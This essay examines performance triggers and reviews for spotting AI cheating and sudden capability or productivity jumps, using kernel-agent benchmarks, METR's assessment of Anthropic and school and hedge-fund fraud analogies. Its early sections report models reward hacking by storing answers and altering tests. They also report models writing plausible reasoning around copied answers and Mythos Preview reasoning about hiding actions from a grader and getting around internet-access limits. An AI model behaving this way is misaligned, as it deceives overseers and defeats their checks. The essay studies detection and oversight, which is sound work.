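*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* shows how common such cheating is. Three OpenAI models made up to 40 attempts at each of 59 problems, in several setups. One check flagged any kernel more than 10 percent faster than the limit. An AI reviewer read the code for cheating, and another program caught attempts that only called existing library functions. The speed check flagged few attempts because most cheats were not fast enough to exceed the limit. Together the checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts per setup, out of as many as 2,360.

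The cheats that stayed within physical limits still greatly inflated the results. In one setup, GPT-5.2's average speedup was 2.85 times with the cheats removed and 5.34 times with them included. The inflated figure was still below the average physical limit of about 7.5 times, so it did not look impossible.

### Transcripts and reasoning

A reviewer can also read what the model did, or have another model read it. This works well when the cheat is visible in the code. In *EvilGenie*, the two best AI judges missed two of about a dozen confirmed cases of stored answers or altered tests, both on problems with faulty tests. The true miss rate could be higher, because people only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged.

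A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its actions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with loopholes, such as a mathematics problem whose ID number was the answer. The models learned to copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it. A larger model then read their reasoning to detect cheating. Its F1 score, which would be 1 if it caught every cheat and raised no false alarms, was about 0.7 in mathematics and below 0.1 in coding. An F1 of 0.7 could mean that the detector misses 30 percent of cheats and that 30 percent of its flags are wrong.

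Anthropic found the same weakness in Mythos Preview. In a small number of training episodes, tools that examine the model's internal activity detected signs of reasoning about the grader that did not appear in the written text. In one case, the reasoning included how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards reasoning that looks harmless. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of Mythos's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards.

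Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured how much of its reasoning a model needed. Their method, TRACE, cuts off the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer at once and records the average reward. A cheating model can often answer correctly after very little reasoning.

Suppose that after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning, a cheating model earns average rewards of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, while an honest one earns 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The areas under their reward curves are 0.90 and about 0.28. TRACE flags a response if the area under its curve exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. In one set of tests, its F1 score was close to 1 in mathematics and about 0.6 in coding.

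TRACE did worse in a later comparison by a team that shares a member with the first. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that TRACE scored at most 0.53 in mathematics early in training, before the cheating became obvious, and about 0.6 on coding and logic questions. Their own method, which compares how training on each response would change the model's weights, scored about 0.8 on coding and logic.

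TRACE could also mislabel a real capability jump as cheating if its baseline comes from a weaker version of the model. A model that has become much better at mathematics may need less written reasoning to find an answer.

### Cheating behind ordinary scores

Nobody has directly measured what share of reward hacking produces a surprising score, but most of the evidence suggests it is a minority. In the kernel experiments, most cheats produced results within physical limits. Many cheats in *EvilGenie* didn't produce a good score. On fair problems, Claude Code wrote 33 programs that stored answers or relied on guesswork, and 26 of them failed the visible tests. A trigger based only on high scores would have missed those 26, though they reveal just as much about how the model behaves when it is stuck.

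Frequent cheating also raises the baseline. If more than half of an agent's past runs used a shortcut, as in *BAITBENCH*, a forecast based on those runs already includes the shortcut's effect, so the next run that cheats won't score unexpectedly high. A new exploit may stand out the first time, but not once its scores are part of the baseline. In the kernel experiments, once one attempt had found an exploit, later attempts tended to reuse it.

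This changes the earlier example, which assumed that 30 percent of faults and cheats would produce a score three standard deviations above the forecast. If the true figure were 5 percent and everything else stayed the same, 500 of 10,000 results would involve a fault or cheating, but only 25 of those would set off the trigger, along with 100 real jumps and 12 flukes. The probability that a flagged result involves a fault or cheating would fall from 57 to 18 percent, and 475 faults and cheats would go unreviewed.

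A performance trigger is therefore best at catching large, new exploits like Sakana's. To find other exploits, overseers also need to check either a random sample of ordinary results or, as Anthropic does, every transcript. They should build the baseline only from scores that have passed such a check.

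## Sudden gains in productivity

"Twice as productive" can mean that people feel they work twice as fast, that they produce twice as much, or that they finish each project in half the time. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a programmer spends four days writing a software feature, two days checking it, and four days waiting for approval. An AI tool cuts the writing to one day, so the programmer feels four times as fast while writing. Each feature now takes three days of the programmer's own work instead of six, so output doubles if there are other features to work on during the waits. But the total time per feature falls only from ten days to seven, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

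People can even be wrong about whether they have sped up at all. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools*, describes a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown is probably out of date because the tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

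### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

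The company reached its target in the tenth month, but output barely changed when the officer announced it. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12 percent on first using AI, then kept rising with use. Doubling over ten months at an even pace means growing by about 7 percent a month. At that pace, a performance trigger with a 20 percent margin would have gone off if it compared each month with the same month a year earlier, but not if it compared each month with the one before.

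He and colleagues compared each developer with his or her own earlier months, because the early AI users had already been far more productive than other developers. They then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling reflects other changes across the company, which could include benefits of AI that reached everyone at once. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

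Anthropic released three new models during the study, and many programmers regarded two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, as a leap in coding ability. The gain from using AI was not clearly larger after any of the releases. This is weak evidence because the company's logs didn't record which model each developer used, but it fits the idea that a productivity jump can come from people learning to use their tools. Overseers who watch only for new models would miss such a jump.

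### What a review of the company would look for

Engineers who know that managers are counting pull requests can split one change into three, so a reviewer would first check whether the count was inflated. In this case the evidence supported the count, because the extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones and more of them added features or fixed bugs. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

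The reviewer would then look at how the code was checked, which the count leaves out. Each person who checked colleagues' code had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Human checking had therefore declined as AI came to write most of the code. Overseers would want to know this even if every extra pull request was useful.

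The share of changes that engineers later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. That is reassuring, but a company may find fewer faults because it looks less closely for them, and a security hole can go unnoticed for months. A reviewer could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of the changes that colleagues approved without comment, along with a sample from before the target. The reviewer should also check for shortcuts that pull requests don't record, such as switching off slow tests or pasting customers' data into an outside tool.

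Where a gain appears also matters. The company's gain was concentrated in newer projects and almost absent in old ones, so a team that reported doubling its output on ten-year-old code would need to explain how. The company also placed no limits on AI use and had enthusiastic managers, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. A baseline copied from this company would be too high for most firms and would make their own sudden gains look ordinary.

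### From code to finished software

The company's target covered work only up to the point where code was accepted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked beyond that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

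| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A trigger that starts a review when output more than doubles would go off for any of the first four measures, but not for projects or releases.

The gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally and both start at one, the standard formula for a single stage of the work is:

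output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are only for illustration. With human effort unchanged, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. Further increases in code, however large, add almost nothing.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. A study of four large app marketplaces found that the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

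Activity can rise even faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that a search of public GitHub projects found 16.46 million commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how much more usable software people got, or even that AI caused the wider rise in activity on GitHub.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" test

If AI helps a company develop more capable models faster, the next model may speed up the work further, and safety staff have less time to prepare for each one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 8 July and includes a threshold for this kind of speedup. There are two ways to cross it. The first is a fixed criterion, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers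 at a competitive cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", is a performance trigger.

The trigger's baseline is the higher of two rates of progress. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline.

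Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms (how much capability it gets from that power) each year, for a ninefold annual gain. At double the rate, its gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

If computing power still only triples in this example, efficiency has to rise 27-fold (81 ÷ 3) in the year, which equals three years of normal efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of efficiency gains, the part of progress that researchers control, to double overall progress.

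The trigger also has an attribution clause. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues. The clause prevents false alarms when a company buys more chips, but it means the cause must be investigated before anyone can tell whether the trigger has been met. Finding the cause is the purpose of a review, so a better design would start the review when the pace passes the margin, then use the cause to decide what to do.

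### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has already carried out an investigation of this kind. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, called the access "unprecedented". It included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. But METR learned when most employees had gained access to each one, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

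METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it said this information could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table describing what was missing. Readers can therefore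 see which conclusions depend on the missing evidence, but they can't check METR's reasoning for them.

### How much faster, and compared with what

In METR's main calculation, scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

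The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Analysts must also assume a distribution of task difficulty, which affects how many points a gain on the hardest tasks is worth. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible reasons why its estimate is only 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

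Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement drew partly on evidence that Anthropic removed, so the public figures don't fully explain it.

### How much of it was AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

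AI research acceleration, in the strict sense, is how many times faster progress is than it would be without AI's help. It is smaller than the total speed-up, which also includes gains from other causes. If the pace rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is 0.72. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

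METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One possible cause is that progress became easier. Epoch AI linked the acceleration it found in three measures of capability to reasoning models, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which let the same research effort achieve more. If the main cause changed over the year, a review that identified the cause in late 2025 would have been out of date by the following autumn. Overseers would have to repeat the review for as long as the fast pace lasted.

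AI contributed mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

### Feeling twelve times faster

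In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their work. The figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for it to run, and the result may be useless.

Staff had also reported large gains from earlier models. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a median productivity multiplier of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users of one such model, though wunan suspects that people overestimate. The reported figure for Mythos Preview was about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this is a strong claim if read literally, because it would mean that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did everything,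 including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. A low-confidence guess in the post's LessWrong thread put the true figure at about 1.55x.

Badly designed surveys make such numbers less reliable. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that its model could not yet automate research, so a poor survey can hide an acceleration as well as exaggerate one.

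Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate gains in productivity, as Demirer and colleagues found. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In the GitHub study, agents that worked alongside programmers raised lines of code by a similar amount, 741 percent, but releases by only 20 percent.

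Kwa (2026) used the eightfold figure and standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference depends on a line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, argued that its researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. The argument starts from the point that AI speeds up the search for better algorithms but not the growth in computing power. Doubling overall progress therefore takes a rise of two to three times in the pace of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then:

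pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays at its usual level, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raised this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and noted that this was close to the staff's own figure of twelve.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the exponent given to labour. The square root sets it at 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the pace takes about five times the labour, and with 0.3 it takes about 39 times. If computing power limited research as tightly as human effort limits software releases in the GitHub study, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that computing power has not limited research that tightly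 so far, but thought a shortage of it could still slow research later.

The threshold doesn't depend on this estimate of labour. Its attribution clause is easy to satisfy, since AI need only be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's guess of 80 percent is well above that. It is less clear that progress has doubled. METR's best estimate from the index is that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the policy's baseline is 20 percent higher than METR's, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

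The trend's shape is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found quite a good fit with a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

The test also allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up at less than twofold.

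The public evidence makes a threshold crossing plausible but doesn't establish it. A trigger that only starts a review could use a lower margin. If it were set at 1.3 times the earlier pace, METR's main estimate, its estimate for all developers and dprkay's slope would each trigger a review, but the lowest of METR's alternative estimates would not. Anthropic's policy allows for this, suggesting that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

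## False alarms, missed alarms and their costs

A trigger with a low margin catches more of the cases that matter, but it also starts more reviews that find nothing. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which there is something to find.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose, using invented figures, that overseers monitor 10,000 results in a year and 100 of them (1 percent) involve something they need to know about. A performance trigger flags 60 percent of those 100 and 2 percent of the other 9,900. That makes 60 correct flags and 198 false alarms, so only about 23 percent of the flags are correct.

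The overseers pay for 258 reviews and get 60 useful ones, or one for every 4.3 reviews. If every review costs the same, the trigger pays for itself only if a useful review prevents harm worth at least 4.3 times the cost of a review. In general, by Bayes's rule:

share of flags that are sound = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The break-even multiple is one divided by that share. With the same trigger, it changes greatly with the base rate:

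| Base rate | Sound flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are sound | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 200 | 3% | 34 |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 160 | 88% | 1.1 |

Nobody has measured what share of AI results warrant review. This base rate is probably higher than the rate for fraud, because a real jump in performance also warrants review if it bears on safety.

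A quick second check, such as rerunning the test and reading the scoring script, can remove most of the false alarms before anyone starts a full review. If 90 percent of the sound flags and 10 percent of the false alarms pass this check, 54 sound flags and about 20 false alarms remain, and the share of flags that are sound rises to 73 percent. If each check takes a twentieth of the work of a full review, the whole process takes as much work as 87 full reviews, or 1.6 for each useful finding.

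The second check also discards six valid flags. Reviewing everything in full would recover them but take about 171 more reviews, so it makes sense only if finding each one justifies more than about 29 extra reviews. An unnoticed ability to help someone build a weapon could easily justify that many, though a scoring bug rarely would, so overseers might skip the second check for tests of dangerous abilities and keep it for other tests.

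### Chicago's suspicious classrooms

The filter has to use evidence other than the surprising score. *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt's study of cheating in Chicago's public schools, gives an idea of how much such evidence can add. The city's annual tests helped determine which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school, so teachers had a reason to cheat. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year.

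Chicago's school system already had something close to a performance trigger. It retested about 100 classrooms a year and had recently begun to pick those with the largest gains. But Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating on these tests.

In spring 2002 the system's chief executive invited the two economists to help choose classrooms to retest. They looked for large gains and, separately, for suspicious answers. Their four measures of suspicion included identical blocks of answers from many pupils and pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong. Three to four weeks after the original test, trained staff retested 117 classrooms with a different version and closely guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this test.

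| Group | Classrooms | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Mathematics: gain over the year | Mathematics: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | no retest | no retest |
| Large gains, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
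| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The last two groups are there for comparison. The 17 classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains, even though their pupils, like those in the other classrooms, might have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, and even though a class that has an unusually good day tends to do worse the next time.

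In mathematics, the likely cheaters had gained 30.0 points and the apparently honest high scorers 28.8. A trigger based on gains alone could hardly have separated the two groups, but the answer patterns did. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was a more useful sign than identical blocks of answers, the most eye-catching pattern. A classroom in the top 1 percent for the first pattern lost about 10 extra points on the retest, compared with about 3 for one in the top 1 percent for identical blocks.

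The method probably flagged some honest teachers. The likely cheaters still had above-average gains in mathematics after the retest, and Jacob and Levitt thought the false positives were concentrated among classrooms with large real gains, which would put the best teachers at the highest risk of a false accusation. Jacob and Levitt also picked mostly extreme cases, so the results don't show how well the method would work on milder ones.

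The school system could afford only 120 retests, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year. Principals at heavily targeted schools resisted, and in a few cases principals and parents refused to allow a retest. The system then investigated the 29 classrooms whose scores had fallen furthest. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, officials fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. These punishments were few relative to the 117 retests, but the system had hardly ever punished anyone before.

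A review can also end without an answer. Education Week's *Possible Cheating Investigated in District of Columbia Schools* (2009) relays a report that large gains at 26 schools in Washington, D.C., prompted the superintendent to request an erasure analysis, a check for answers that had been erased and changed. The city's education agency, OSSE, later told school leaders that the analysis of the 2008 tests was inconclusive and that looking further would not be a productive use of time and resources. In the invented example, if a third of the sound flags ended this way, only 40 of the 258 reviews would be useful and the break-even multiple would rise from 4.3 to about 6.5.

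### The accuracy of hedge fund screens

The SEC has never published the hit rate of its own inquiry, but academics have tested similar screens on past cases. In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, Bollen and Pool (2012) checked whether funds accused of wrongdoing had shown odd patterns in their returns, such as too few losses or too many repeated figures. They compared 195 problem funds with 8,575 others, according to Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011).

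One of the flags was for returns that looked random. Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* reports that 51 percent of funds charged with reporting violations had such returns, compared with 23 percent of funds with no known problem. Most flags would still be false, because funds with no known problem are far more common. Even if the 51 percent rate had applied to all 195 problem funds, the flag would have picked out about 99 of them along with 1,972 other funds. Only about 5 percent of flags would have been correct, so to break even, each review of a problem fund would have had to prevent harm worth about 21 times the cost of a review.

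Bollen suggested that some of the other funds might be at higher risk of fraud but not yet charged. This is a fair point, since a screen's apparent false alarms can include cases that nobody has investigated properly. But even if one in ten of those 1,972 funds were an undiscovered fraud, only 14 percent of the screen's flags would be correct.

A screen based on how firms were run did better than the random-returns flag. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) used the disclosures that firms must file with the SEC, which cover past violations, conflicts of interest and monitoring. The 5 percent of firms with the highest predicted risk accounted for 29 percent of fraud cases and more than 40 percent of the money lost. Fraud was almost six times as common among these firms as among firms in general. The same ratio for the random-returns flag is about two, partly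 because that flag picks out nearly a quarter of all funds.

The break-even calculation depends more on the share of losses a screen catches than on the share of cases. The frauds that Dimmock and Gerken's screen caught were, on average, at least 1.6 times as large as those it missed, so counting cases understates its value. They also found no evidence that investors received better returns for bearing the risk of fraud, so a screen for high returns alone would have missed many of these firms.

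The nearest equivalents for an AI developer would be facts about how it produces its scores. Overseers could ask whether the team that built a model also ran the tests, whether the developer has had to correct earlier scores, and whether outsiders can read the transcripts. A surprising score deserves a fuller review when the answers to these questions are poor.

### Jaime Escalante's calculus class

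A famous false alarm in American education, though less simple than it looks, involved Jaime Escalante's calculus students at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles, where most students were Mexican American and from lower-income families. The Los Angeles Times' *Jaime Escalante dies at 79* reports that two of his students passed the Advanced Placement exam, which can earn college credit, in 1978, followed by seven of nine in 1980 and 14 of 15 in 1981. In 1982 all 18 passed, seven of them with the highest score. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exam, then invalidated 14 of the scores.

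The company's stated reason was suspicious similarities between the solutions on the 14 papers, not the high scores. The result was hardly surprising given Escalante's record, since his pass rate had risen only from 93 to 100 percent, but it was far more surprising for a school that had nearly lost its accreditation a few years earlier. The students thought nobody would have questioned their scores if they had been white, a charge the company strongly denied.

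Twelve of the 14 took the exam again and passed. Two students told Jay Mathews, a Washington Post reporter, that some cheating had occurred, but later retracted this. Mathews saw ten of the original papers and found the same silly mistake in nine of them. He concluded that the nine had copied an answer even though they knew the material.

The retest showed that the students knew calculus, but it couldn't show whether they had copied. The 12 cases were false alarms if the company wanted to know whether the scores overstated the students' ability, but it may have been right about most of them if it wanted to know whether anyone had broken the rules. People who review AI models face the same two questions. A model that copies a leaked answer may also be able to solve the problem itself. It would then do well on fresh questions, but overseers would still want to know that it copies when it can.

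The same company did investigate students because of jumps in their scores. Education Week (1993) describes two students whose scores had risen substantially since they last took the SAT, a college admissions test. One of them, Brian Dalton, sued to make the company release his scores and won. Haney, a researcher involved in the other case, complained that the company did not explain its procedures adequately or consider evidence that students offered in their defence. A performance trigger for AI could avoid some of this trouble if developers knew in advance what evidence would clear them.

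### What false alarms cost

The time reviewers spend on false alarms is their easiest effect to estimate. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Reviewing all 198 false alarms in the invented example at that scale would take one person more than 100 years, while checking each for an hour would take about five weeks. A sensitive trigger is therefore practical only if most reviews start small and grow when the first evidence justifies a closer look.

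Delaying a launch can cost much more than paying the reviewers. If a flag held up a launch until the review ended, nearly eight in ten delays would be caused by false alarms, at the rates in the example. The delays would also hurt customers, including those who wanted the model for protective work such as finding flaws in their own software. Running the first check while the developer prepares the release would avoid much of the delay, provided someone has the authority to stop the release if the check reveals a problem.

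False alarms may also cost more than sound ones, since a useful review at least repays some of the trouble. With 198 false alarms for 60 sound flags, the break-even rule becomes:

value of a useful review ≥ cost of a sound review + 3.3 × cost of a false alarm

If stigma and delay make a false alarm cost twice as much as a sound review, the required value rises from 4.3 to 7.6 times the cost of a sound review.

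The stigma of a review is hard to measure, but a dispute in schools shows the harm it can do. Education Week (1988) reported that a group of Los Angeles teachers said they would not give any standardised tests until officials apologised for accusations of cheating. The district denied that it had accused them. People can feel accused even when officials believe they have only asked a question, and the overseers then lose the cooperation they need for the next review. An AI developer might have to explain a flag to investors and customers who assume that the developer cheated. Reviewing a few ordinary results along with the surprising ones would make a review look less like an accusation.

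Finally, people who hear many false alarms begin to respond slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. When 23 percent of flags are sound, a reviewer who handles ten flags has a 7 percent chance of finding nothing. When 5 percent are sound, as with the hedge fund flag, the chance is about 60 percent, and a reviewer who found nothing in ten flags would naturally be inclined to skim the eleventh. If reviewers cleared half of the flags in the invented example without looking, they would find only 30 of the 100 cases that matter, yet every flag would be recorded as reviewed.

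Bing's alert for experiments that make too much money usually points to a serious bug, so reviewers don't learn to expect false alarms. Overseers of AI could track the share of flags that turn out to be false alarms. If reviewers have stopped expecting to find anything, overseers could raise the margin that triggers a review or add a better filter.

### How frequent testing multiplies false alarms

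Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a developer runs many tests. If a developer runs 50 tests on a model every week, a rate of 2 percent per test will produce an average of one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. If the tests' errors are independent, only about a third of weeks will pass without one. A control chart that signals for scores three standard deviations high has a false alarm rate of 0.135 percent, which would still produce between three and four a year on average.

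The usual remedy is a stricter margin. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week down to about 2 percent, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.04 percent. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the margin must rise from about 2.1 standard deviations to about 3.4. But if a model's true performance on one test rises by three standard deviations, the stricter margin lowers the chance of detecting the gain from 83 to 36 percent.

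Repeating the test is often better than using a stricter margin. The overseer keeps the looser margin but starts a review only if the model exceeds it again on a second run with fresh questions. The chance of two flukes in a row is 2 percent times 2 percent, which is again 0.04 percent. A real gain of three standard deviations exceeds the margin on both runs 69 percent of the time, almost twice as often as with the stricter margin. Each flag requires one extra run, which takes few resources compared with a review. But someone should still look at an implausibly high first score, because an exploit might work on the first set of questions and fail on the second.

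These calculations overstate the number of separate alarms if the tests share a weakness. One bug in a scoring program they all use could set off 30 alarms at once. Those alarms need only one review, and a developer that counted them as 30 independent signs would greatly overestimate the evidence for a capability jump.

### What a performance trigger misses

The trigger in the first example missed 40 of the 100 cases that mattered. It would miss some kinds of case however well overseers set the margin, because it responds only to unexpectedly strong performance.

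The simplest cause of a missed alarm is steady growth. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that each model will score 8 points more than the last on a test of hacking skill, and the trigger requires a score 10 points above the forecast. Scores can then climb from 20 to 84 over nine models without setting it off. Forecasting a danger accurately doesn't make it smaller, so this kind of trigger can't replace fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities.

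Fast progress can also become part of the baseline. If models improved for a year at the faster pace in one of Anthropic's calculations (28.8 points a year), the newest model would be about ten months ahead of the old trend line but exactly on a line fitted to recent models. Overseers can keep the old line, as Anthropic did, but after a few years it will be so far below current models that every result sets off the trigger. They then need to decide what pace they can safely supervise, which they can't work out from a trend line.

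Frequent cheating raises the baseline in schools as well as in AI tests. Jacob and Levitt noted that cheating in 2001 might have inflated the scores they used as a baseline for measuring gains in 2002.

Other harmful behaviour never raises the score to a surprising level. In the 21 Chicago classrooms with suspicious answers and ordinary gains, pupils seemed to have made slightly more than a normal year's progress in reading, but a retest put the real figure at about half a year. Jacob and Levitt attributed this to bad teachers cheating to hide how little their pupils had learned. Cheating by a weak AI model can also leave its score looking ordinary, and so can behaviour like Mythos Preview's attempts during training to get around limits on its internet access.

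Random checks can find cases the trigger misses, but they take many reviews. After the trigger flags 258 results, the remaining 9,742 contain the 40 missed cases, so a reviewer choosing at random would need about 244 reviews to find one. Random checks are more useful for estimating how many cases the trigger misses, but the sample still has to be large. A sample of 300 would have a 29 percent chance of containing none of the 40, which might lead the overseers to believe that the trigger had missed nothing.

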